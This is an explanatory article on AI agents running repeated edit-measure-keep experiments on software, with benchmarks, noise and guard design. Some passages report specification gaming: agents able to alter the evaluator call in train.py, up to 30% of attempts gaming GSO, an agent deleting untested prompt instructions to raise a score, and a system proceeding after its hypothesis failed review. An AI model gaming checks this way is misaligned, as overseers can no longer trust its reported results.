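# Autoresearch loops: using AI agents to run repeated experiments on software, and how far the results hold in real systems

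## What an autoresearch loop is

An autoresearch loop is a cycle in which an AI agent changes a piece of software, measures the result, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. The agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands by itself. Overnight, it might try about a hundred changes and keep the few that improve the score. The first well-known loop worked on the training of a small language model, and others soon worked on ordinary software. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, ran a variant on the company's template engine.

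The name comes from *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a repository that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of computer vision at Tesla, released in March 2026. It gives an agent a small but working program for training a language model and lets the agent experiment overnight on a single graphics processor (GPU). Fortune (2026) called the pattern the "Karpathy Loop". The repository is a good place to learn the parts of the loop because it contains little besides them.

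### Three files and a five-minute clock

The first file, prepare.py, downloads the training text and holds the code that scores a finished model. It serves as the evaluator, the fixed program that runs the software and returns its score, and the agent may not edit it. The second file, train.py, defines the model, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights after each error) and the training procedure in about 630 lines, according to Garry's List. The agent may rewrite any of it. The third file, program.md, is a page of plain English instructions for the agent, and only the human edits it. Karpathy proposes that the researcher work on this page instead of the Python code.

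Each experiment trains a new model from scratch for exactly five minutes, not counting startup. That allows about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 in a night. The fixed time limit also allows very different designs to be compared on equal terms, such as a large model that learns a lot from each step and a small one that gets through more steps. But a faster GPU fits more training into five minutes, so a different design may work best on it, and Karpathy warns that people on different hardware cannot compare their results.

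Written out, the cycle looks like this:

```
read program.md
best = score of the unmodified train.py        # the baseline
repeat until a human stops it:
    read train.py and the log of past results
    edit train.py to try one idea
    commit the edit
    train for 5 minutes, then compute the score
    if the run finished and score < best:
        best = score                           # keep the commit
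    else:
        revert to the last kept commit
    add the commit, score and a short description to the log
```

The baseline is the score of the software before any change. The keep rule is the condition a change must meet to be kept, which here is any reduction in the score. A commit is a snapshot in the version-control system git, so going back after a failure takes one command.

The agent runs this cycle itself by following the procedure in program.md, with no separate program driving it. Its permission checks are switched off so that it never stops to ask for approval. The ban on editing prepare.py is therefore only an instruction. The code that stops the clock and the line that calls the evaluator are both in train.py, which the agent is free to change, so the loop relies on the agent to leave them alone. Very little in the repository would stop an agent from raising the score in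 a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming.

Karpathy's loop also has no guard beyond the requirement that the run finish. A guard is a pass-or-fail check, such as a test suite, that a change must pass regardless of its score. The omission does little harm here because a change that makes the model train badly also worsens the score. But a loop that scores a web server only on response time could keep a change that makes the server faster by skipping half its work.

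*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) gives pseudocode for a stricter version of the loop. The agent changes one variable per experiment and, before each run, must log its motivation, the related literature and the exact change. It rereads the log at the start of every session. A language model retains nothing between sessions on its own, so the log also serves as the loop's memory.

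### The metric: validation bits per byte

The metric is the number the loop is meant to raise or lower. Karpathy chose validation bits per byte (val_bpb), where lower is better.

A language model reads text in tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The more probability it gives to the token that really comes next, the better it predicts. The evaluator takes a stretch of text that the model did not train on (the validation text), adds up the penalties for all its tokens, and divides by the length of the text in bytes:

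val_bpb = −(1 / number of bytes) × Σ log₂ p(token | all the text before it)

A model that guessed evenly among the 256 possible values of a byte would score 8. A score of 1 means the model gives the correct text, on average, a probability of one half per byte.

The score divides by bytes, whereas most training programs divide by tokens. This matters a good deal in a loop where the agent may change anything, including the vocabulary. If the agent enlarges the vocabulary, the same text splits into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to guess, so the average penalty per token rises even if the model predicts the text exactly as well as before. Shrinking the vocabulary lowers the per-token figure without any improvement in prediction. The number of bytes in the text stays the same, so neither change moves the score by itself.

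### The first results

In the first chart Karpathy published, the agent had run 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. According to the chart's labels, which Garry's List reproduces, the first improvement came from halving the batch size from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. The batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights. Other changes it kept lengthened the final phase in which the learning rate falls, made the model one layer deeper, or reduced how much earlier text some layers can use.

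One kept change read "random seed 42 -> 137". A seed fixes the random numbers from which training starts, and swapping one for another improves nothing, so the lower score was luck. A reader pointed this out in a thread that simonpure had opened on the forum Hacker News. Karpathy later noted that the new seed brought no gain in the following run, and that another of the 15 changes, a gradual warm-up of the learning rate, also failed to reproduce. This is noise, the variation in a score when the same software is measured again, and a rule that accepts any lower score will sometimes accept it.

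That later run, on the night of 8 March 2026, made 126 experiments and lowered val_bpb by 0.0282, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. This means the probability the model gave to the correct text rose from about 50.1% to about 51.1% per byte, which is a respectable improvement for five minutes of training but not one that a person chatting with the model would notice. The 126 experiments did not produce the whole gain, because the agent had read the report of an earlier session and started by applying its best findings.

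In a longer and better-known run, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, according to Fortune; freeCodeCamp, a site of programming tutorials, gives the same counts as approximate. Karpathy then carried the changes over from the 12-layer model used in the loop to a 24-layer model in a separate project, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a compact program for building a chatbot from scratch. The project keeps a public ranking by "time to GPT-2", the number of hours a machine with eight H100 GPUs needs to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a composite of 22 tests. In his entry for 9 March 2026 in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy reports a fall from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%, and credits all of the improvements to a private version of autoresearch.

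CORE scores are noisy, but luck is unlikely to explain the 11%. Karpathy trained the previous version seven times with identical settings, and its scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with three of the seven below GPT-2's 0.2565. His five identical runs of the new version averaged 0.2690, higher than the best of the seven older runs, even though the new models trained on about 8% less text for their size.

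The result also bears on a concern that a user raised under the agent's report. The loop scores every experiment on the same validation text, so after enough experiments it may settle on changes that happen to suit that text. Overfitting is improvement on the measured cases that does not carry over to others. The usual check is a held-out test, which scores the loop's final product on cases the loop never sees. Judging a model twice as deep on a set of tests instead of bits per byte comes close to a held-out test, provided the private loop used the same metric as the public one.

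The leaderboard doesn't show how much each change contributed, because Karpathy reports a single time for the whole stack. Measuring that would require an ablation, which removes one change at a time and records the effect. The contributions are probably uneven, because some findings from small models do not hold in large ones. A month earlier, Karpathy had found by hand that a 26-layer model trains better with a batch of a million tokens, double the size tuned for 12 layers. The public loop's first improvement had come from halving the batch size. Both results can be right, since a smaller batch allows more updates in five minutes, but copying the loop's setting into the larger model would have moved its batch size in the wrong direction.

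Human changes produced a larger gain than the 11% on the same ranking, cutting the time from 3.04 hours in late January to 2.02 in early March. The largest single cut, from 2.76 to 2.02, came from switching to a different collection of training text. In the public repository, that choice is made in prepare.py, which the agent may not edit. The choice of which file the agent can edit therefore limits which improvements the loop can find.

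Later in 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on a related contest to reach a target score in as few training steps as possible. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. A Claude Opus model set the record at 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. People had already worked hard to lower the record, so the 2% gain is stronger evidence of persistence than its size suggests. In a further round, which used a program.md as its rulebook, Prime Intellect required claimed records to pass a test of statistical significance, which guards against lucky random seeds.

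All these scores come from a machine and a fixed set of text. A score computed from stored data or a simulator, without live users, is an offline metric. When a loop works on software that people use, its changes can also be judged by A/B tests and speed measurements. An A/B test randomly assigns live users to the old or the new version and compares outcomes. A lab measurement records speed under set conditions on a test machine, as with Karpathy's hours, while a field measurement records it on real users' devices.

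### What is old in the method and what is new

Without the language model, an autoresearch loop is hill climbing, one of the oldest search methods in computing. It alters the best solution so far, keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise reverts it. Hill climbing has always missed pairs of changes that help together but hurt alone, because it reverts each change that lowers the score.

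FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, deals with this by keeping a population of programs. It shows a language model a few high-scoring programs, has the model write a new one, runs that through an evaluator and adds it to the population if it works. A human supplies most of the program, and the model rewrites one function inside it. AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, edits much larger pieces of code. Karpathy's loop is a cruder search because it keeps only one current version and builds on that, but its agent has far more freedom. It can open any file, read error messages, and look back over the log to work out why recent ideas failed.

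Critics most often cite automated hyperparameter search as the precursor to autoresearch loops. Hyperparameters are the settings that a person fixes before training, such as the batch size or the learning rate. Usually, a person lists the settings and a range for each, and an algorithm uses the scores of earlier combinations to pick the next one to try. Fortune reports the complaint that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the family of techniques that includes hyperparameter search. Karpathy replied in the simonpure thread that the agent can change code arbitrarily, so "the notion of a 'hyperparameter' dissolves", that it can close in on a good value step by step where a conventional sweep tries many at once, and that it needs no human to adjust the code. Karpathy also conceded there that many of the changes the agent made by default were tuning.

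Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, put the complaint to the test in March 2026. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's train.py and gave nine search methods 24 hours of GPU time each, three times over with different seeds. All started from a val_bpb of about 0.991. These are the average best scores of some of them:

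| Method | What it could change | Best val_bpb (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | any code in train.py | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | any code in train.py | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| TPE, a classical algorithm | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Hybrid of a classical algorithm and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

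The agent confined to the 14 settings did worse than random search, making only small changes near the starting point and barely improving the result. The same model did much better when it could edit code, and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly matched TPE. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the stronger model falls short of the best classical method, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the spread between seeds, and three seeds are too few to settle the question. The comparison also favored TPE by starting it from ranges a person had chosen by hand, and favored the language models by leaving out their inference time. On a well-tuned program whose settings someone had already listed, a language model of early 2026 therefore had no clear advantage over an algorithm that needs little compute, and the best result came from using both.

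Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues the opposite, based on 10,469 experiments that Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance, and hyperparameters within an architecture explained only 6%. This shows that architecture mattered on that task, but it is weaker evidence about what agents can invent. Li's agents chose configurations from a menu of options, including six image and video models and five encoders, and the largest effect came from picking a model built for video over models built for still images.

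In a second round, later in March 2026, Karpathy changed the instructions in program.md to have the agent look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public contest in fast training. The agent still did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new components into the model, some of which helped. The time to GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. A search limited to a list of 14 settings could not have added those components. However, the ideas came from people, as did the hint about where to look.

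### Systems that write whole papers

People also use "autoresearch" for more ambitious systems that pick a question, run experiments and write the paper. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) lists Karpathy's repository alongside AI Scientist-v2, which is one of these more ambitious systems. Both kinds run experiments without supervision, but they differ in how the quality of their work is judged.

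*Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes one such run, on a statistical method for ocean temperatures. The system worked for almost 14 hours over two rounds and made 1,625 calls to a language model. In the second round, which lasted about six hours, the experiments took 78.7 seconds of computing time. Much of the rest was spent proposing and criticizing hypotheses and drafting and revising a four-page manuscript, with scored reviews between the stages. The reviews caught two serious bugs, one of which had made the confidence intervals meaningless. However, the hypothesis failed its review twice and used up its allotted attempts, and the system went on to the experiments anyway.

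An autoresearch loop uses scores rather than judgment to decide which changes to keep. The evaluator scores each change, and the keep rule compares that score with the last one and reverts the change if it is worse. This limits the loop to software that someone has already found a way to score.

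## Choosing software work that suits the loop

An autoresearch loop needs software that can be scored, but plenty of such software is still a poor choice because the score takes hours to compute or because nothing the agent may edit can change it much. Five conditions usually determine whether software suits a loop, and a team can check them before running any experiments.

### Five conditions

The score a loop optimizes has to measure the actual goal, and the harder that goal is to measure directly, the more human checking each kept change needs. In Listen Labs' *Autoresearch At Listen*, Ole Petersen describes how the company, which runs interviews moderated by AI, tried loops on tasks ranging from easily measured ones to matters of taste. Measuring database query time took only a short script, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made some queries more than twice as fast. For detecting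 emotions in video, the company had examples labeled by people, but a better score could hide errors that had only moved from one category to another, so a person had to weigh each gain. For an assistant that answers clients' questions about their data, a second language model judged whether each answer met a list of criteria, but many of the failures it flagged were not failures. Written reports were even harder to score. Language models are poor at rating reports on a scale, so the loop could only have them pick the better of two versions.

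Evaluation time limits how many ideas a loop can try. Karpathy's loop tries about 100 in a night. A full evaluation of Listen Labs' assistant takes about two hours, so only four fit in the same night, and Petersen writes that the company never found a good fix for this. The score must also be steady, or noise will hide the small gains that make up most of a loop's progress.

Tests have to catch breakage, because agents cause a lot of it. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models to speed up widely used Python libraries. The share of tasks on which a model's changes failed the libraries' own tests ranged from 9% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 45% (GPT-5 mini). Tests also need to be broad as well as strict. When no evaluation case used a certain type of chart, the agent at Listen Labs tended to delete the instructions for drawing it from the prompt, because a shorter prompt looked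 like an improvement.

The part the agent may edit must have room for improvement. For speed, the limit can be calculated with a profiler (a tool that records where a program spends its time). If the editable code accounts for a fraction *f* of the running time, even eliminating that time makes the whole program only 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. If *f* is 20%, the limit is 1.25 times. The fraction can also be zero without anyone noticing. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash optimized a matrix routine and then found that the application called a different one.

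Finally, the loop must be able to undo a change completely. Git restores files, but it does not restore deleted database rows, recall emails or empty a cache. Listen Labs gave its agent a local copy of the database for this reason, although this added infrastructure to maintain.

The table turns these conditions into a checklist and applies it to four common tasks.

| Question | Slow build | Database query | Ranking formula | Page redesign |
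|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the number stand for the goal? | Yes: minutes per build | Yes: response time on realistic data | Partly: agreement with results that people labeled | No: the goal is what visitors understand and do |
| Is the evaluation fast and repeatable? | Minutes, on an otherwise idle machine | Usually seconds | Seconds to minutes | Often weeks of visits |
| Will tests catch breakage? | Yes, if they run on the finished program | Yes, if they compare the rows returned | Only for the kinds of query in the test set | They catch broken links but not confusion |
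| Is there room? | Profile the steps the agent may edit | Inspect how the database executes the query | Score the best possible order of the same candidates | Nobody knows beforehand |
| Can the loop undo a change? | Yes, if it also clears build caches | Yes for the query; test new indexes on a copy | Yes, if it also clears stored results | Yes for the files, but not for what visitors saw |

Builds and database queries are good candidates. A build needs separate timings for a fresh build and for a rebuild after a small edit, because a change can speed up one and slow down the other. Listen Labs timed each version of a query from a developer's machine against the production database, and the gains mostly carried over to production. Petersen advises measuring in a realistic production environment when pursuing the last few percentage points, and warns that the fastest version was sometimes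 too complicated to keep.

The redesign fails the first question. A team can still use the loop on parts that pass, such as the size of the page's images or the time its scripts take to run, and leave the layout to designers and live tests. The ranking formula falls in between, and whether it suits the loop usually depends on how much room for improvement remains.

### Sixty experiments on a production search

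Hoberman's *I Ran 60 Autoresearch Experiments on a Production Search Algorithm* reports a 2026 trial on such a formula. The search system finds 100 candidate articles by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then reorders the articles with a hand-tuned formula that rewards matching keywords. Claude Code could edit only the file containing the formula.

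The test set held 20 queries, such as a request for hiking trails near Aspen. For each one, Hoberman reviewed the top 50 results and marked the articles that answered it. Precision at 12, the share of the first 12 results that are relevant, made up 80% of the score. The other 20% was mean reciprocal rank, which reaches 1 when every query has a relevant article in first place. Each query needed two slow calls to outside models. Edits to the formula could not affect the models' responses, so Hoberman stored them, which cut an evaluation from six minutes to about 30 seconds.

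In the first round the agent tried 44 changes and kept three. It gave keywords more weight, especially for queries about places, made the keyword bonus grow exponentially, and then raised the weights for general queries again. The score rose from 0.6933 to 0.7200. Precision at 12 rose from 0.6292 to 0.6500, which means that 156 of the 240 top-12 results across the 20 queries were relevant, up from 151. There was no held-out test, so the gain on other searches may be smaller.

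Hoberman learned more from the 41 rejected changes. Rewarding query words in titles brought up irrelevant articles, and dividing keyword counts by article length favored short ones. Removing a correction for keywords that repeat what the embeddings already capture made the results worse, so the correction was useful. Hoberman also concludes that drawing on 150 or 200 candidates instead of 100 doesn't help, but the experiment couldn't show this. Every article counted as relevant came from the existing search's top 50, so the articles added by a larger pool could never count as relevant or improve the results.

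The second round froze the new formula and let the agent rewrite the prompt with which a small model, Claude Haiku, extracts keywords from a query. The first two changes appeared to raise the score. Hoberman then cleared a cache by hand and the gains vanished. The production code saved Haiku's output in Redis, a fast data store, under a key computed from the query alone. When the agent changed the prompt, the evaluator looked up the same query and got back the output of the old prompt, so it had never tested the edit. (Hoberman does not explain why the score rose instead of staying put.)

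The fix is to build the key from everything the loop can change, which here means both the prompt and the query. Before starting the loop, a team can check for such faults by replacing the prompt with nonsense. If the score doesn't fall, the evaluator is not running the edited code. Hoberman's stored answers were safe in the first round only because the agent could not edit anything that produced them.

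With the cache cleared, the loop kept none of its 16 prompt changes. Every change that improved results for queries about places worsened them for queries about activities. Hoberman attributes this to the first round having fitted the formula to the old prompt's output, so that the formula and the prompt needed tuning together. This is plausible, but Hoberman did not test it by running a joint search.

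Hoberman thinks the gain of 0.03 was probably not worth the effort, but values knowing that the next improvement must come from better embeddings or a different kind of ranking model. The post calls the existing ranking "near-optimal". Forty-one failed attempts by one agent are some evidence for that, but a weak agent would also fail this often even if the ranking could be improved.

### How often agents miss gains that exist

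Optimization benchmarks help here because their tasks are known to have room for improvement. Three of them start with real projects as they were just before an expert sped them up, and compare the agent's patch with the expert's. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a performance test and counts a task as solved only if the patch is correct and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup. *SWE-Perf* (2025) names the functions to improve and times the project's own tests. Ma and colleagues supply a slow workload and divide the agent's speedup by the expert's.

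Two newer benchmarks are closer to a loop because they give the agent hours to test and revise. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets 36 tasks, from sorting routines to training language models. Each starts from a working program with much room for improvement, and the agent has between two and 12 hours. On speed tasks, a solution earns 0.5 for matching the speedup of a human reference and 1 for reaching the square of that speedup. If the reference is 10 times faster than the baseline, a solution must be 100 times faster to earn full marks. Liu and colleagues allow eight hours on each of 32 scientific programs and score the agent by the share of running time it saves on inputs it has not seen.

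| Benchmark | Tasks | What earns credit | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102, from 10 codebases | Correct, with at least 95% of the expert's speedup | Claude Opus 4.7: 44% of tasks (July 2026) |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | Correct, with faster runs of the project's tests | MiniMax M2.1: 0.031 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498, from nine Python libraries | Correct; speedup relative to the expert's, where 1 is parity | MiniMax M3: 0.348 (June 2026) |
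| AutoLab | 36 | Progress from the baseline (0) past the human reference (0.5 on speed tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.68 (June 2026) |
| Accelerate Bench | 32 | Correct; share of running time saved | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 67.4% (November 2026) |

The GSO figure comes from Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, and the next two come from LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* and *SWE-Perf* pages, which each list only one model. Such scores go out of date quickly. In May 2025 no model solved 5% of GSO's tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, according to GSO's winter 2025 update. The 44% needs some discount because Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts gamed the benchmark while passing its tests.

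The SWE-fficiency score understates how well agents do on a typical task. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of tasks but scored 0.148, because Ma and colleagues combine the task results with a harmonic mean, which the worst results dominate. They set the lowest possible result for a task at 0.001. An agent that equaled the expert on 497 tasks and got 0.001 on the last would score 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. The score therefore measures how rarely an agent misses a huge speedup, which is worth knowing, but it is a poor measure of the usual gain.

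Some of the tasks are also unsound. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the experts' patches on four types of cloud machine. The patches met the benchmarks' own standards in every rerun for 411 of the 498 SWE-fficiency tasks, 39 of the 102 in GSO and only 11 of the 140 in SWE-Perf. Since even the experts' patches do not reliably pass SWE-Perf, a low score on it is very weak evidence that an agent is bad at optimization.

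AutoLab is more informative about loops. Xu and colleagues ran 17 models three times on each task and found that how persistently a model measured and revised its work predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did. On one task, speeding up a component of language models called attention, Claude Opus 4.6 cut the running time from about 750 milliseconds to 18 over 44 rounds of feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models stopped improving at 50 to 80 milliseconds, already better than the human reference of 100. Grok 4.20 ran the evaluation once and quit early. Other models took too long. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, spent so much time thinking between steps that it ran out of time before following up its best ideas.

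The correlation alone doesn't show that persistence causes success, since a capable model also has more good ideas to try. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues put four models into different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), including one that told the model not to submit at the first success. On 25 tasks, that harness raised MiMo-V2.5's average by 0.20 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 0.13 compared with the standard harness, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.03. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 with a third, lightweight harness and 0.64 with the one that discouraged early submission, which cost about five times as much per attempt. An autoresearch loop also makes a model keep trying, and it should help most with models that rarely find the answer on the first try.

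Of the five, Accelerate Bench tested the most recent models. All 16 of its agents produced correct programs on at least 26 of the 32 tasks, so they differed in how much faster they made the programs. The top two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, each at least doubled the speed on 22 or more tasks. The other 14 agents did so on eight to 17, and nearly a third of their correct programs were less than 1.25 times as fast as the original. Liu and colleagues also followed 31 runs by older models in which an agent had produced several correct versions. In 19 of those runs, the last version was more than 5% faster than the first, but only 26 of 70 revisions were faster than every earlier version. Long stretches without progress are therefore normal, and a loop that stops after a few failures will often stop too soon.

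### Telling an exhausted task from a weak agent

The clearest evidence on this comes from *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, in which Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) planted faults to slow down seven web applications, each made of many small programs that call one another over a network. They ran nine combinations of model and harness three times on each of the 65 faulty versions. The best combination, GLM-5.2 in the OpenHands harness, recovered 42% of the lost speed on average. More than half of all 1,755 runs scored zero. In nearly half of those, the agent had made correct, permitted changes that brought no gain, and a log of such changes looks just like the log of a finished task.

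In one case DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the main fault, a lock that made requests wait for one another, but left it unchanged because the operations inside it looked fast. Under heavy traffic that lock had made the application 141 times slower. Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max had a similar problem on a hotel-booking application, where it scored 0, 0 and 75.3 in three runs. In the two failed runs, it identified the wrong part of the system as the cause after only reading the code.

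A team can test the loop by undoing an optimization its engineers made last year and running the loop on the result. If the agent can't recover that known gain, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist. Success is less conclusive, because the remaining gains may be harder to find than the old one.

Restarting an agent is often better than letting it continue, because a fresh attempt isn't tied to the first attempt's diagnosis. In GSO's early trials, o4-mini solved about 9% of tasks with eight separate attempts of 50 steps, and 2% with one attempt of 400 steps, the same total number of steps.

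Poor results can also come from an agent that doesn't measure performance. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max a profiling tool, and its average score was 47.7, compared with 37.9 to 40.2 in its three earlier runs. They tried this only once, and results got worse on two of the seven applications. On *PerfBench*, a set of 81 performance bugs in .NET projects, a standard agent fixed about 3%. It fixed 20% when researchers had it benchmark its own fix, according to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026). If a loop stalls and its log contains no profiles, the agent may never have examined the slow code.

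Trying a second model after the first fails is more informative for some kinds of work than for others. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), the speedups that different models achieved on one group of C and Fortran routines had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.96. The models largely struggled with the same routines, so a second model's failure there adds little information. On machine-learning routines for a GPU, the correlations were lower, from 0.10 to 0.71.

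Rejected changes are also worth retesting, because hill climbing misses those that work only in combination. Liu and colleagues measured the effects of individual changes in an optimized program for simulating quantum circuits. One change delayed loading some large libraries until the program needed them. On its own, it made the program 1.01 times as fast. After another change had sent more circuits to a simulator that did not need those libraries, the same delay made the program about 6.4 times as fast.

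If an agent fails and an engineer already suspects where the gain lies, giving the agent that plan shows whether it had trouble finding the idea or carrying it out. In 2025, Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini descriptions of the experts' solutions, and it still solved only 5.7% of tasks on a single attempt. The descriptions helped a little, but that model had more trouble writing the code than finding the idea.

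Hoberman's ranking formula passes some of these checks. The agent tried varied ideas, and the log includes believable explanations for many of the failures. But Hoberman used only one agent, tested on 20 queries, and did not report the score of a perfect ordering of the same candidates, which would have shown how much room was left for improvement. Computing that score and running a second agent would have taken hours, much less work than replacing the embedding model.

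## Building the benchmark and the rule for keeping a change

A team has to write the rule for keeping a change last, because the rule depends on how much the score varies when nothing has changed. The team first has to choose a workload (the requests, files or test cases that the software will process), use one machine for all runs, measure the baseline several times and decide which losses it will not accept.

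### The workload and the machine

The benchmark's workload should resemble what the software does in use, because the loop will speed up whatever the workload contains and may slow down the rest. For a web server, a sample of recorded requests in their real proportions is better than a few requests an engineer thought of. Important but rare requests barely affect an average, so they need separate checks.

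The number of cases matters too. With the outside models' answers stored, Hoberman's search formula should get the same score every time it runs, but a different set of 20 queries would have given a different score. Only more queries can reduce that error. Repetition does help with timings, because the same request takes longer on some runs than on others. Logging the score of every case is also useful, because it can show when a lead depends heavily on one case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one setup that led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, where a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

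Everything except the code under test then has to stay the same, including library versions, input data and the state of caches. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), which describes a loop for speeding up molecular simulations, forbids the agent to change the evaluator, the molecules, the baseline's records or the convergence criteria, which define when a calculation has finished. If the agent could loosen those criteria, it could make the program faster just by stopping calculations early.

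Timings on rented cloud machines can vary widely between runs of the same program. In *Duet Benchmarking* (2020), Bulej, Horký and colleagues ran one benchmark many times on an idle dedicated server and on a public cloud machine. The slowest and fastest results differed by about 16% of the average on the server and about 150% in the cloud, mostly because other customers' programs compete for the same hardware. *AdapBench* (2026) calls absolute timings impractical in the cloud unless the tester accounts for this interference. Testers usually deal with it by measuring the old and new versions together and using only the difference.

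The simplest way to compare the old and new versions is to interleave their runs in random order, so that a slow hour affects both. Bulej and colleagues instead ran both versions at the same moment, each on its own virtual core, and took the ratio of the two times. Their confidence intervals were on average five times narrower than with interleaving on Java and Scala benchmarks, and 37 times narrower on a suite of processor benchmarks. Because an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, interleaving would need about 25 times as many runs to match a fivefold improvement. When they shuffled the pairs, so that each ratio came from two unrelated moments, nearly all of the advantage disappeared.

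### The baseline and its noise

The next step is to measure the unmodified software repeatedly using an A/A measurement, which runs the whole comparison with the same version on both sides. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise or a fault in the setup.

Each repetition has to restart everything that a real experiment would restart. A program's memory layout and some of the compiler's decisions stay fixed while it runs, so 100 timings from one process may agree closely but differ from those of the next process. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, found a similar problem when training small language models. The changes being tested had improved the results by 0.3% to 2%, and Thomas trained seven more models to check whether that was noise. Changing the initial weights affected the result quite a lot, while changing only the randomness during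 training hardly mattered. Repeating the training with the same initial weights would therefore have led to a serious underestimate of the noise.

Software that contains a language model gives results that vary between runs, even with settings that should make it repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents built on three open-weight models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that check the fixes. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose the same words every time, did not help.

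The usual measure of noise is the standard deviation (σ) of the repeated scores. An estimate of σ is typically off by about 24% with 10 runs and about 16% with 20. The extra ten runs are usually worth doing because the number of runs needed for later decisions grows with σ².

### Guards and the other metrics

Many guards are pass-or-fail checks. For example, *pi-autoresearch* (davebcn87, 2026), a tool for running autoresearch loops on any software, runs an optional script of tests and type checks after each successful benchmark.

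Other guards limit how much a number such as memory use can worsen relative to a reference version. Using the current version as the reference is a mistake, because small losses add up. If every change may use 2% more memory than the version before it, ten changes can add 22%. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) compared checks against the current version and the starting version in simulated loops where improving one category of task often harmed another. Some category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs that checked against the current version, but in fewer than 1% of runs that checked against the starting version.

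Hamm and Zhang also had a small model, Qwen3-4B, rewrite its own prompt for six categories of puzzle. In 13 of the 30 runs with no check on individual categories, the score in one category fell by more than 0.20 at some stage while the average rose. One edit raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 but cut the geometry score from 0.29 to 0.08. Later edits reversed all of these losses, so they would have hurt only a team that deployed an intermediate version. Limiting how far each category could fall below its starting score prevented these losses, but reduced the average gain from 0.44 to about 0.38.

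Guards on noisy measurements also reject some good changes by chance. If ten guards each independently reject 5% of harmless changes, about 40% of harmless changes would fail at least one. Each guard's tolerance should therefore be wider than the noise in its measurement.

Teams that care about several metrics can optimize one and ignore the rest, combine them in a weighted sum, or optimize one and set limits on the others. The first option is the simplest. davebcn87's *autoresearch-create* tells the agent that "Primary metric is king" and that secondary metrics rarely affect a decision. Anything that neither the metric nor a guard covers can then get worse.

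A weighted sum covers more, but its weights determine how much of a loss on one measure a gain on another can offset, and people may not have thought those trade-offs through. The EnrichNode wiki's *Autoresearch Loop* page describes a loop for software that collects contact details from websites. Its score gives up to 40 points for the extraction rate and 10 for phone coverage, among other things, and the loop keeps a change that adds at least 2 points. It would therefore keep a change that raised extraction by 10 percentage points and cut phone coverage by 20, because the score would gain 4 points and lose 2.

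The choice of measures in a combined score can reverse the verdict on a change. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes a tool that tells a coding agent which existing tests its change might break. The paper suggests scoring agents by the share of issues resolved minus the regression rate multiplied by a weight greater than 1. In a trial on 100 issues with Qwen3-Coder 30B, the agent resolved 31% without the tool and 29% with it. The share of existing tests that its patches broke fell from 6.1% to 1.8%, so if that is the regression rate, the agent scores higher with the tool at any weight above about 0.5. But the share of patches that broke at least one test rose from 30.2% to 33.3%, and with that figure in the formula, the agent scores lower with the tool at every weight.

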